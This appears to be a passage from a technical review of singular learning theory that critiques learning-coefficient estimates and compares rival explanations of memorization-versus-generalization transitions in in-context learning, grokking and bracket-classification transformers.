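Deep linear networks are the largest networks with known learning coefficients. Many different sets of weight matrices have the same product, so the best weights of such a network form a complicated set. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with theoretical values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. Their plots show close agreement, both at exact solutions and at solutions found by SGD.

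Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in the comparison. Lau and colleagues generated the weights at random but compared every estimate with the lowest coefficient among all the optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the true value at the point they measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed weights whose exact coefficient they could calculate. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate ones, where many surfaces of optimal weights meet. Others were "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate.

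Plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the method used for the regression transformers, was one of five samplers tested. Its estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special points. Larger steps did little to correct this and made more runs fail numerically. In networks with about 10 million weights, the average error at special points was near zero for some step sizes, but a significant share of runs at those step sizes diverged.

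Temperature can cause part of this error. The special points have multiplicity greater than 1, as does the loss $a^2b^2$, which has a coefficient of $1/2$. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a million data points, so $n\beta$ was about 72,000. For this loss at that temperature, a perfect sampler confined to the square $-1 \le a, b \le 1$ gives 0.42, which is 15% too low. At $n\beta = 30$ it gives 0.31, which is 37% too low. Temperature cannot explain all of the error, since two of the other samplers slightly overestimated the coefficient at special points.

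Those two samplers adjust the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although both gave values too high at generic points. When the steps are too large, the sampler based on the RMSProp training method returns enormous values or none at all, so the problem is easy to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain Langevin sampling in a small language model could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning.

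These tests used very different conditions from the studies of competing solutions:

| Study | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, polygons | 587 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | 30 | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland, linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

Deep linear networks are also a relatively easy case. Their coefficient always equals half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the set of best weights, whereas in other networks it can be lower. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, still cite both tests as validation for the localized sampling they use to study how networks respond to changes in their data.

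### Convergence checks in the regression study

Carroll and colleagues used the Geweke test to check the chains for 25 saved networks from different runs and stages of training. The test compares the average over the first tenth of a chain's retained samples with the average over the last half. A result between −2 and 2 suggests that the chain has settled, but most chains were far outside this range. Carroll and colleagues set the result aside because the test reacts to very small trends when the samples lie close together.

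They relied instead on the drift between the same two averages, as a percentage of the overall average. It was below 1% for 16 of the 25 networks and below 2% for 22. But the two averages cover periods only about 1,000 steps apart, and the sampler needs far longer to spread out along the directions in which the loss rises most gently. If the percentages refer to the loss itself, they also understate the drift in the coefficient, because the estimator subtracts the starting loss. For an average loss of 3, a 1% drift changes the estimate by 0.9.

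They also checked the chains against each other using the Gelman–Rubin statistic. But all the chains for a network start from the same weights, so they can agree closely even if none has explored the slow directions.

The chains that most clearly failed to converge were those for the final networks from runs with few tasks. These networks represent the memorizing solution in the comparison with ridge. If the losses along their chains were still rising, the memorizing coefficients are too low and the true crossing with ridge comes at a smaller $M$; if the losses were falling, it comes at a larger $M$. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for all networks to make the comparison fair, and accepted that some chains would converge less well.

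### Ordering, differences and critical sample sizes

The estimates can best be trusted to rank solutions whose coefficients are far apart. In the linear-network benchmark, the two adaptive samplers ranked the networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. However, those networks varied widely in depth and width, so many of their coefficients were probably far apart. Ranking two solutions of a single network is harder when their coefficients are close, and the memorizing and ridge coefficients must be close near the number of tasks where they cross. The estimates support the claim that memorizing a very short list of tasks is simpler than ridge, but they do not determine the exact number of tasks at which this changes.

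Differences between estimates are less reliable. Subtracting one estimate from another removes the error only if both have the same error, and in the benchmark the error depends on how degenerate a solution is. Plain Langevin sampling underestimates the coefficient at the most degenerate points, so it can exaggerate the gap between a simple solution and a complex one. For the pentagon and the hexagon, the errors partly cancel, and the estimated difference is 1.32 where the derived one is 1.5. But the same sampler found a difference of 0.88 between the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon, whose derived coefficients are equal.

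Predicting a critical sample size requires an accurate estimate of the difference between the two solutions' learning coefficients. Using the estimated difference of 1.32 in the polygon calculation, with the full squared error and the prior constant, moves the predicted switch from 601 to about 538 samples. Based on the variation between chains, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.33 if all ten chains for each polygon are counted. One standard error in either direction gives a range of about 430 to 655 samples, which doesn't include any uncertainty about the constants. In the regression study, the temperature and convergence problems make even such a range hard to justify.

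Estimates at many temperatures could give a better prediction. Write $N$ for $n\beta$, and let $Z(N)$ be the region's posterior mass when $N$ multiplies the loss. The derivative of $-\log Z(N)$ with respect to $N$ is the average loss over the sampled weights, so

$$\hat\lambda(N) = \frac{d}{d\log N}\Bigl(-\log Z(N) - N L_n(w^*)\Bigr).$$

An estimate at finite temperature is therefore the slope of the free energy, minus its loss term, against $\log N$. Adding up these slopes from a very small $N$ to the actual number of data points, which statisticians call thermodynamic integration, gives the free energy, including the constants that the usual formula leaves out. This method requires the actual prior in place of the artificial pull, and chains that stay in one solution's region even at high temperatures, where they escape most easily. Carroll and colleagues varied $n\beta$ only to tune their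 sampler, so their estimate for each network gives only one of these slopes.

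## 2024 to 2025: other explanations of the same regression transitions

The estimated learning coefficients fit the order in which transformers approach ridge and the memorizing predictor, but not the timing of the switch. Between October 2024 and June 2025, four groups explained such switches without using the coefficient. Only one tested its explanation on regression; the other three worked with classification or Markov chains, where a network can also either memorize its training data or use the examples in the prompt.

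### Complexity as compressed file size

The regression account keeps the tradeoff between loss and complexity but measures complexity differently. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorizing predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where $\eta$ is the logarithm of its odds against ridge:

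$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L(M)$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the $M$ training tasks. $K$ is a predictor's complexity in bits. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted and are unrelated to the sampler settings with the same names.

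To measure $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues bundled each predictor's Python code with any data it needs, compressed the bundle with four standard programs, and took the smallest result. Ridge needs only its code, but the memorizing predictor also needs the list of tasks, so its file grows with $M$. This penalty is part of the prior and stays fixed during training, while the complexity term $\lambda \log n$ in the free energy formula grows with the data.

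A network extracts less from its data than an ideal Bayesian learner would, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace the number of training steps, $N$, with a smaller effective number, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes evidence build up more slowly than the number of steps. They justify it with scaling laws, the observation that a network's loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of training.

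The researchers trained small transformers on 4 to 4,096 regression tasks for 100,000 steps. They fitted the formula's three constants to 11 runs at once, using 80% of a grid of training steps and task numbers and holding out the rest. They repeated the fit for other prompt lengths, task dimensions and network widths. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average.

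That figure is easier to reach than it seems, because the two predictors often agree, especially late in a prompt, and any mixture of them would then predict well. Wurgaft and colleagues ran a better test by measuring where the network lies between the two predictors, as a relative distance that is 0 at ridge and 1 at the memorizing predictor. This distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's weight. No result based on the learning coefficient is nearly as precise, although the formula's constants were fitted to the same networks' behavior.

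Each constant was necessary. Without $\beta$, the formula penalized long task lists too heavily. Without $\alpha$, it predicted memorization much too early, as the free energy formula does when it counts every training sequence as a data point.

The formula does not explain how a network first reaches ridge. At $N = 0$ only the complexity term remains, so the formula would place an untrained network close to ridge whenever the task list is long. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after a short initial period, once a mixture of the two predictors fits the network reasonably well.

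The compressed size also does not measure how hard a method is for a transformer to carry out. This was a problem in another of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, classification, when the items had 16 dimensions. For short lists, the two predictors' files were about the same size, but the networks behaved as if memorizing were much simpler. To get a good fit in these cases, they multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. They suggest that a measure tied to the architecture, such as the learning coefficient, could improve their account.

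### Whether the formula explains the threshold

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which the network is halfway between the two predictors:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

As $M$ grows, the numerator increases and the loss gap shrinks, and the exponent magnifies both effects. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the fraction in brackets makes the switch come four times as late. A network trained on a long list can therefore stay near ridge throughout a normal run. In this account, $N^*$ is finite for every finite list, so the task diversity threshold is a very long delay.

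Most of the delay comes from discounting the data, not from the new complexity measure. In Carroll and colleagues' run with 362 tasks, the list of tasks would take about 93,000 bits at 32 bits per number, which lowers the log odds of memorizing by about 64,000 if $\beta = 1$. The loss gap is at least 0.6 per sequence, so about 107,000 sequences would cancel the penalty if each counted fully. The network had trained on that many by step 105, but it was still at the ridge solution at step 150,000. To keep it there, the formula has to count fewer than one sequence in 1,400.

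Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can therefore reproduce the threshold that the free energy formula missed, but the explanation depends on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Scaling laws describe how fast a network's loss falls, and it is not obvious that the same exponent should determine which of two solutions the network learns. One could check this by measuring $\alpha$ from the loss curves and using that value in the formula, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the predictions they wanted to explain.

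They tested the growth of $N^*$ in a simpler task, in which the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from one of $M$ urns. The time to the switch grew faster than linearly with $M$, as predicted. Reaching the switch took up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and up to 10 million with 512, in both cases longer than the formula predicted. Many runs with a constant learning rate seemed to level off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor. Lowering the rate during training sometimes helped, but in regression the benefit disappeared when the initial warmup lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

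Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only move toward ridge, which was based on the distance to ridge alone. In Wurgaft and colleagues' own runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge and the memorizing predictor, and approached the memorizing one faster. But these runs lasted only 100,000 steps, and a rising relative distance doesn't guarantee an eventual switch, particularly since some of the relative distance curves level off early.

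### Two mechanisms that form at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, explain a similar threshold by the speed of learning. For their classification task, they draw $K$ random items before training and give each a label of +1 or −1. Each prompt shows 100 labeled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can answer by remembering the item's label from training or by copying the label from the prompt, but only copying works for new items.

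A one-layer transformer memorized when $K$ was well below 10,000 and copied when it was well above. The obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorize. To test it, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which one part memorizes, a separate part copies, and the prediction depends on the sum of their outputs. Two numbers describe the copying part: $a$, how sharply it picks out the matching item, and $v$, how strongly it uses that item's label. Early in training they follow

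$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{r}{T}\,(e^{a} - c\,v), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{r}{T}\,v\,e^{a},$$

where $T$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $r$ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. As memorization improves, $r$ shrinks, and the copying part learns more slowly because less error remains to correct. If memorization finishes first, copying never forms.

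When memorization does not interfere, copying takes time proportional to $T$ to learn. In separate experiments on the memorizing part, its learning time grew as about $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold $K$ proportional to $T^{1/0.7}$, or about $T^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy then trained the original transformer with different prompt lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. The memorizing part could learn every list they tried, up to 50,000 items, so its capacity did not set the threshold.

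The theory also predicts that small differences in the initial weights decide the outcome near the threshold. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks either learned to copy early or never did, with few cases in between. Neither the free energy formula nor Wurgaft and colleagues' formula explains this split, since neither depends on the initial weights.

The theory explains the later switch from copying to memorizing less well. Once copying works, little error remains and memorization slows dramatically. In the simplified model, copying then fades only if a penalty shrinks the weights of the copying part more strongly than those of the memorizing part. In regression, the memorizing predictor's lower training loss favors a switch even without such a penalty.

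Treating the two parts as separate, interacting only by reducing each other's remaining error, is also a simplification because it leaves out how they might help each other form. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a classification task in which the network finally settled on a mixture of memorizing and using the prompt. Copying from the prompt appeared temporarily because it and the mixed strategy helped each other form, even though they also competed.

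### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Some tasks have more than two competing solutions. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states. A network can predict the next state by identifying which training chain produced the sequence, or it can estimate the next state from the sequence alone. Either method can use counts of single states or of pairs of neighboring states, which gives four algorithms, each with an exact formula.

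At each stage of training, Park and colleagues found the weighted average of the four algorithms that best matched the network's predictions on training chains. They then used that average to predict the network's performance on new chains. With 64 training chains, the network first used single-state counts from the prompt, then pair counts. After about 1,000 steps, it began to shift toward identifying a training chain from its pairs. The weighted average correctly predicted that performance on new chains would improve suddenly and then decline.

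This is good evidence that several algorithms coexist inside one network and that their proportions change. It does not explain the proportions, because Park and colleagues fitted new weights at every point in training and for every number of chains. Wurgaft and colleagues count that this can require more than 900 fitted numbers, compared with three in their own formula. Park and colleagues suggest that memorizing eventually dominates because it has the lower training loss, and that the order before then depends on how quickly a given network can form each algorithm.

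Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair counting from the prompt by a factor of 16. With only two states per chain, networks kept memorizing even with 2,048 chains. When each input symbol encoded a transition instead of a single state, the phase in which networks identified chains from single-state counts disappeared. These results suggest that it matters how easily a network can implement an algorithm, and a file-compression measure of the algorithms would miss at least the effect of network width.

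### Accuracy as examples accumulate

The fourth account compares how accurate each method is with the data available so far. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, study classification with a model that has a memorizing predictor, a predictor that uses the prompt, and a gate that chooses between them for each input. The gate should pick the predictor with the lower expected error on new data.

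For an item seen $n$ times in training, with $C$ possible labels, a good memorizing predictor has an expected loss above the minimum of at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

This excess shrinks as $n$ grows. The prompt-based predictor's error has a floor, because some examples in the prompt have irrelevant labels. Predicting from the prompt therefore works better for rare items, and predicting from memory works better for items seen often enough, provided their labels are predictable.

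The bound has the same form as the complexity term of the free energy. A table entry with $C$ possible labels has $C-1$ free probabilities, so its learning coefficient is $(C-1)/2$ if none of the true probabilities is zero. Dividing $\lambda \log n$ by $n$ gives the excess loss above. Chan and colleagues' account is therefore close to a separate free energy comparison for each item, except that it omits the complexity term for the prompt-based predictor.

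The test used small transformers and data sets of 64 to about a million examples. Every network trained for 50,000 steps, so the results compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not stages of one run. Additional networks, trained on prompts that were always relevant or never relevant, were used to estimate how accurate each method could be. With larger data sets, memorizing became about as accurate as using the prompt, and the main network no longer used the prompt. This change occurred at smaller data set sizes for common classes than for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, networks still used the prompt at larger data set sizes. When the noise in the inputs was doubled, use of the prompt did not disappear at any size tested.

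The results follow the trend that the account predicts, but Chan and colleagues do not predict the data set size at which a transformer should switch. They found the same trend with images of handwritten characters. They also trained a language model, Gemini Nano 1, to remember where eight people live, then gave it prompts that placed them in other cities. The original model always followed the prompt, while the retrained one sometimes gave the memorized city.

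### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Tested on | More tasks, items or chains | Larger network | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient | Regression | Later switch to memorizing | Needs new estimates of $\lambda$ | Memorizing wins if the network can represent it |
| Compressed size | Regression, classification, urns | Switch delayed more than in proportion | Earlier switch, through a refitted $\beta$ | Memorizing wins for every finite list |
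| Speed of learning | Classification | Copying has time to form first | Depends on which mechanism speeds up more | Copying lasts unless a penalty weakens it |
| Competing algorithms | Markov chains | Using the prompt becomes more likely | More memorizing, as observed | The algorithm with the lowest training loss takes over |
| Relative accuracy | Classification | Use of the prompt lasts longer | No specific prediction | More data favor memorizing if it is more accurate |

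Under all five accounts, greater diversity should favor the general method, at least for a time, so increasing the number of tasks can't distinguish them. Changing the network's size also does little to distinguish them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorize more, but they represented this by fitting a smaller $\beta$ for each width. A wider network may learn to memorize faster, have more capacity, or have a lower learning coefficient for the memorizing solution, and any of these would produce the same trend.

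A more useful experiment would slow down one mechanism without changing the solutions. If only loss and complexity determine the preferred solution, it should stay the same, but if speed determines it, the threshold should move.

### Slowing one mechanism

Gibson and colleagues ran this experiment on Markov chains in 2026. In that setting, the general method depends on an attention pattern focused on the previous state. They reduced the gradient for this pattern during training but left the network's calculations unchanged. With the normal gradient, networks began to learn the general method at about 94 chains. Reducing the gradient roughly doubled that number.

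The intervention doesn't change the loss at any setting of the weights or the volume of good weights around a solution, so the learning coefficients and free energies stay the same. The shift is therefore direct evidence that speed helps determine which solution training reaches. In a second test, Gibson and colleagues gave the network the identity of the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This result is harder to attribute to speed alone, because knowing the chain makes memorizing simpler as well as faster.

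The threshold at 94 chains separates networks that memorize directly from those that generalize first. In Carroll and colleagues' regression study, the corresponding change occurs somewhere between 4 and 16 tasks, where the estimated learning coefficients also cross. A difference in learning speed could produce the same change even if the coefficient played no role. One could test this by slowing only the ridge mechanism in regression and checking whether the change moves away from the crossing.

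At the upper end, Gibson and colleagues' results differ from Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. The formula always gives a finite switching time, but the curve Gibson and colleagues fitted to the length of the generalizing phase becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. This estimate is an extrapolation, because no run can show that a network will never memorize. Runs closer to 7,000 chains could still help distinguish the two curves, since they separate most clearly there.

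### Changing the tasks without changing their number

Two studies from November 2026 derive the rise and fall of generalization from training itself. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) calculates loss curves for gradient descent in a simplified model. The training loss falls with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

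Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, revisit the regression task of Raventós and colleagues with models that combine fixed features of the prompt and learn only the weight on each one. These models learn simple polynomial functions of the prompt before more complicated ones. The memorizing predictor is a sum of such polynomials. Its terms up to degree three depend mainly on the average and spread of the training tasks and together approximate ridge regression. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the task list.

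In this account, ridge is a rough approximation of the memorizing predictor that a model learns on the way to memorizing. The number of tasks matters only because a larger random sample more closely matches the normal distribution it came from. Turnbull and Simon checked this by training a model with fixed random features on four carefully placed tasks in three dimensions. The model generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorized the four after a billion training examples.

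Turnbull and Simon then tested 12-layer transformers, which can learn their own features. Every training list had 256 tasks, but the lists differed in their fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a normal distribution and reflects departures from it in the tails and overall shape. With an ordinary random list, adjusted only to have the right average and spread, the network approached the ridge solution and later memorized the training tasks. When they reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its original value, memorization came later. When they removed it, the network kept generalizing until the end of the run.

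The two altered lists are equally long and both symmetric around zero, so they should compress to about the same size. Their memorizing predictors also differed only slightly in loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would therefore predict similar switching times for both, but the times differed. The length of the task list may be a good measure of complexity for random lists only because it correlates with finer statistical properties.

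The result is less of a problem for an explanation based on the learning coefficient, which depends on how the network represents a solution and could differ between two lists of the same length. But Turnbull and Simon did not estimate the coefficient, and their explanation does not need it. One could estimate it for networks that had memorized the ordinary list and for networks that had memorized the list with the reduced cumulant. If the coefficients were equal, they could not explain the delay. If the coefficient were higher for the list with the reduced cumulant, either it or the order of learning could explain the delay, and telling them apart would again require changing the speed of one mechanism without changing the solutions.

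## 2026: rival solutions that fit the training data equally well

Most moves between solutions in the polygon and regression experiments lowered the loss, which training does anyway, so they are weak evidence that complexity matters. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well allow a cleaner test because their free energies differ only in the learning coefficient term, apart from constants. If training behaves like the posterior, a late switch between two such solutions should lower $\lambda$. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ should give the simpler solution odds of 200,000 to 1.

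### Grokking in a quadratic network

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. It can memorize the answers for its training pairs or learn a rule that works for all $p^2$ pairs. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues derived learning coefficients for a network whose $K$ hidden units square their inputs:

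$$f(x) = V(W^\top x)^2.$$

The input $x$ encodes the two numbers as $2p$ zeros and ones, and the model has one output for each of the $p$ possible answers. The loss is squared error.

Early in training, the hidden weights $W$ stay close to their random starting values while the output weights $V$ fit the training answers. Cullen and colleagues treat $W$ as frozen in this regime. If no hidden unit's response is a combination of the others', each of the $pK$ output weights adds $1/2$ to the coefficient:

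$$\lambda_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12\,pK.$$

Later the hidden units learn features of the task, and the derived coefficient becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac12\,K_{\text{eff}}\,(3p-1),$$

where $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of active units, those with nonzero output weights. An active unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. One direction is flat, because doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four changes nothing.

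With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, as in one of the reported runs, the memorizing coefficient is 27,136. The generalizing coefficient is lower only if at most 343 units are active. If all 1,024 are active, it is 80,896, about three times the memorizing value. The formulas therefore predict a fall in complexity only if the network stops using at least about two thirds of its hidden units.

Even that may not be enough, because the second formula assumes that unused units add nothing to $\lambda$. A unit with zero output weights still responds to the input, so moving those weights away from zero changes the network's predictions. If the hidden units' responses are linearly independent over the data, the output weights alone make $\lambda$ at least $\tfrac12 pK$, the full memorizing value. The generalizing solution could still be simpler if many units' responses were linearly dependent, because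 some combinations of output weights could then change without affecting the predictions. But the theorem assumes that the active units' responses are linearly independent.

The derivation of the memorizing formula assumes that the network fits all $p^2$ pairs, including those held out for testing, but a network that does this has already generalized. The theory also assumes a large sample, while Cullen and colleagues typically trained on 40% of the pairs. When $p = 53$, that is about 1,120 examples, far below the coefficients themselves. The derivations therefore don't establish which solution is simpler, and the argument depends on the estimates.

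### Estimates before and after the switch

Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only the training pairs. The curve closely followed the loss on the held-out pairs, and the estimate fell, as predicted, when the network began to generalize. They found similar curves for other values of $p$, other widths and other training settings.

The final estimates grew linearly with both $p$ and $K$. This only weakly supports the generalizing formula, because the memorizing formula and the total number of weights, $3pK$, grow in the same way. Cullen and colleagues take the growth with width as a sign that a wide network does not contain the narrow network's solution plus redundant units. But if unused units still add to $\lambda$, the estimates would also grow with width in a network that did.

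The fall in the estimate during training could also come from a change in curvature. The sampler took 700 steps of size 0.0001 from each checkpoint, with $n\beta = 30$ and a pull of $\gamma = 5$. By the end of the chain, a direction of curvature 1 contributes about 0.39 to the estimate instead of $1/2$, and a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.08. The estimate would therefore fall if the loss surface became gentler overall, even if $\lambda$ stayed the same. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler settings, so they kept the settings fixed and relied on comparisons, but this doesn't remove the sensitivity to curvature.

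Their estimates also followed the test loss in a transformer that learned modular addition without grokking, so the correlation doesn't depend on a delayed switch from one solution to another.

Other measurements of the same task differ in direction. At a hackathon, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the coefficient for a single-layer network in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*. A reader commented that the curve did not show where generalization began. The estimate rose more steeply around that time, but the falling training loss could explain this.

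*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the prediction. Extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs left the training loss almost unchanged and greatly improved test accuracy, but the volume of good weights around the network shrank. The same experiment on images of handwritten digits did not show as large a reduction. Volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the scale of the weights, so it can shrink without any rise in $\lambda$. Still, this volume is a closer guide than the limiting exponent to how much posterior weight a solution would get at a realistic sample size.

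*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports evidence for the prediction. Its entropy measures how many weight settings share a given training loss and test accuracy. Generalizing settings have higher entropy than memorizing ones, and training can reach them, but AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stays among the memorizing settings for a long time. The higher entropy can be consistent with the shrinking volume because entropy counts all generalizing settings in weight space, while the volume surrounds a single trained network. Many small regions together can hold more of the posterior than one large region.

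### What drives a switch at equal loss

Once a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero on each example and SGD stops changing the weights. A later switch to a rival solution requires something else, such as weight decay, noise from another source or a small remaining training loss.

Weight decay can favor one of two solutions that fit the data equally well, regardless of their learning coefficients. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) attributes the late switch to the weights moving along the set of zero-loss settings toward a smaller norm. Cullen and colleagues also used weight decay, with a baseline strength of 0.00001. This penalty acts like a prior centered on zero, which affects only the constant term in the free energy. Their networks may therefore have switched because the generalizing solution had smaller weights.

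*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking can also happen without weight decay, for a model that classifies inputs into two groups. One input feature determines the label exactly but has a small size $\varepsilon$. The other $d$ features are random noise, which the model can use to fit the labels of its $n$ training examples. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each noise feature by a single weight.

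The noise weights settle quickly, and training accuracy can be high while test accuracy is still poor. The useful feature takes time of order $1/(\varepsilon q)$ to learn, where $q$ is the share of the labels' variance that the noise features leave unexplained. In one experiment with 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $q$ is about 0.1, so this time is about 1,000 units, compared with order 1 for the noise weights. Too much weight decay prevented the model from reaching 95% test accuracy.

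This delay can occur without a difference in learning coefficient. It also shows why equal accuracy is not enough for the test. With fewer noise features than examples, the noise weights can classify the training set correctly without reducing the squared error to zero, and the remaining error drives the model toward the useful feature. Once the noise features can fit the labels exactly, $q$ is zero and the error no longer drives the model toward that feature. With weight decay, the model then settles on a solution that does no better than chance on new data.

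The results for learning rate are also mixed. Cullen and colleagues measured the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and test accuracy, counting only runs that eventually reached 95% test accuracy. Higher learning rates gave smaller gaps and lower peaks in $\hat\lambda$. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep training away from complex memorizing solutions. A simpler possible explanation is that the parameters must move a certain total distance during the slow part of learning, and larger steps cover it in fewer epochs.

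In another experiment, higher learning rates had the opposite effect. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 127, close to the smallest amount of data that allows generalization. Training with Adam produced generalizing solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a memorizing one at 0.005. Tian attributes this to small steps keeping the weights in the region that leads to the general rule. If larger steps simply favored solutions with low learning coefficients, and the general rule had the lower one, raising the learning rate should have favored generalization.

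### Two ways to check brackets

*Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, changes the training data to influence which solution a network learns, rather than only tracking the coefficient. Their transformers classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. The competing solutions are a nesting rule, which accepts a sequence only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, and a counting rule, which accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

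The training set had 200,000 sequences, half of them valid. It left out every sequence on which the rules disagree, such as two closing brackets followed by two opening ones, so both rules classify the training data perfectly. The omitted sequences are used to test which rule a network uses. A network that uses the nesting rule rejects them and has an accuracy near 1, while one that uses the counting rule accepts them and has an accuracy near 0.

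To find influential examples, Wang and Murfet sampled weights near trained networks and calculated a susceptibility for each training sequence $x$:

$$\chi_x = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(w),\,\ell_x(w)-L(w)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell_x$ is the loss on that sequence and $L$ is the average loss. If the value is positive, giving the sequence more weight should raise the solution's estimated coefficient. They compared 1,024 sequences, using the three networks with the highest test accuracy to represent nesting and the three with the lowest to represent counting. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the best small change to the data is to weight each sequence by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

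The sequences with the largest differences had recognizable patterns, so Wang and Murfet generated more of them, in two kinds that both rules reject. An "almost nested" sequence is valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. In an "almost equal" sequence, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the sequence as opening brackets outnumber closing ones.

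To make one new data set, the researchers replaced 36,600 invalid sequences with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. This raised the share of almost nested sequences among the invalid ones from about 0.5% to 37%. To make the other, they removed 67,100 invalid sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones, raising their share from about 4% to 70%. They then trained 100 new networks on each of the three data sets.

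| Training data | Change in $\hat\lambda$ for nesting | Change in $\hat\lambda$ for counting | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Large rise | Very small | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Large fall | Smaller fall | 0.497 |

As intended, the almost nested data raised the estimated complexity of the nesting rule, and all 100 networks learned the counting rule. The almost equal data, which were meant to make the counting rule more complex, lowered the estimated complexity of both rules, but more so for nesting. This relative change still favored nesting, and more networks learned it, though many did not.

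### Whether reweighting changes the coefficient

The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. Wang and Murfet used estimates from existing networks to choose the new data, and the solutions that newly trained networks learned shifted in the intended direction both times. Once learned, both rules classify every added sequence correctly, so the added data did not directly train the networks to give particular test answers.

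It is less clear that the learning coefficient caused the shift. Suppose a solution fits every sequence exactly, and reweighting changes no sequence's frequency by more than a factor of 100. The average loss at any nearby weight setting then changes by at most a factor of 100, which leaves the true $\lambda$ unchanged, just as multiplying the loss by a constant does. In practice a classifier's loss does not reach exactly zero, but the argument suggests that much of the measured change came from curvature. The estimate was sensitive to curvature at the sampler settings used. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 500$, a direction of curvature 5 contributes only $1/4$ to the estimate.

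A change in curvature can still alter the posterior through the constants in the free energy. Almost nested sequences became about 74 times as common among the invalid ones, which could add as much as about 2.2 to the free energy per direction, and the total over many directions could be large. But this mechanism differs from the one the equal-loss rule describes, and its effect does not grow with $\log n$.

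The susceptibility also differs from the change in the estimated coefficient. It predicts how the original average loss responds when the sampled weights shift, whereas an estimate on the new data uses the new average loss. In a quadratic bowl, reweighting the data can change the original average loss over the sampled weights without changing the coefficient. This difference may help explain why the almost equal data lowered the estimates. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method based on very small changes.

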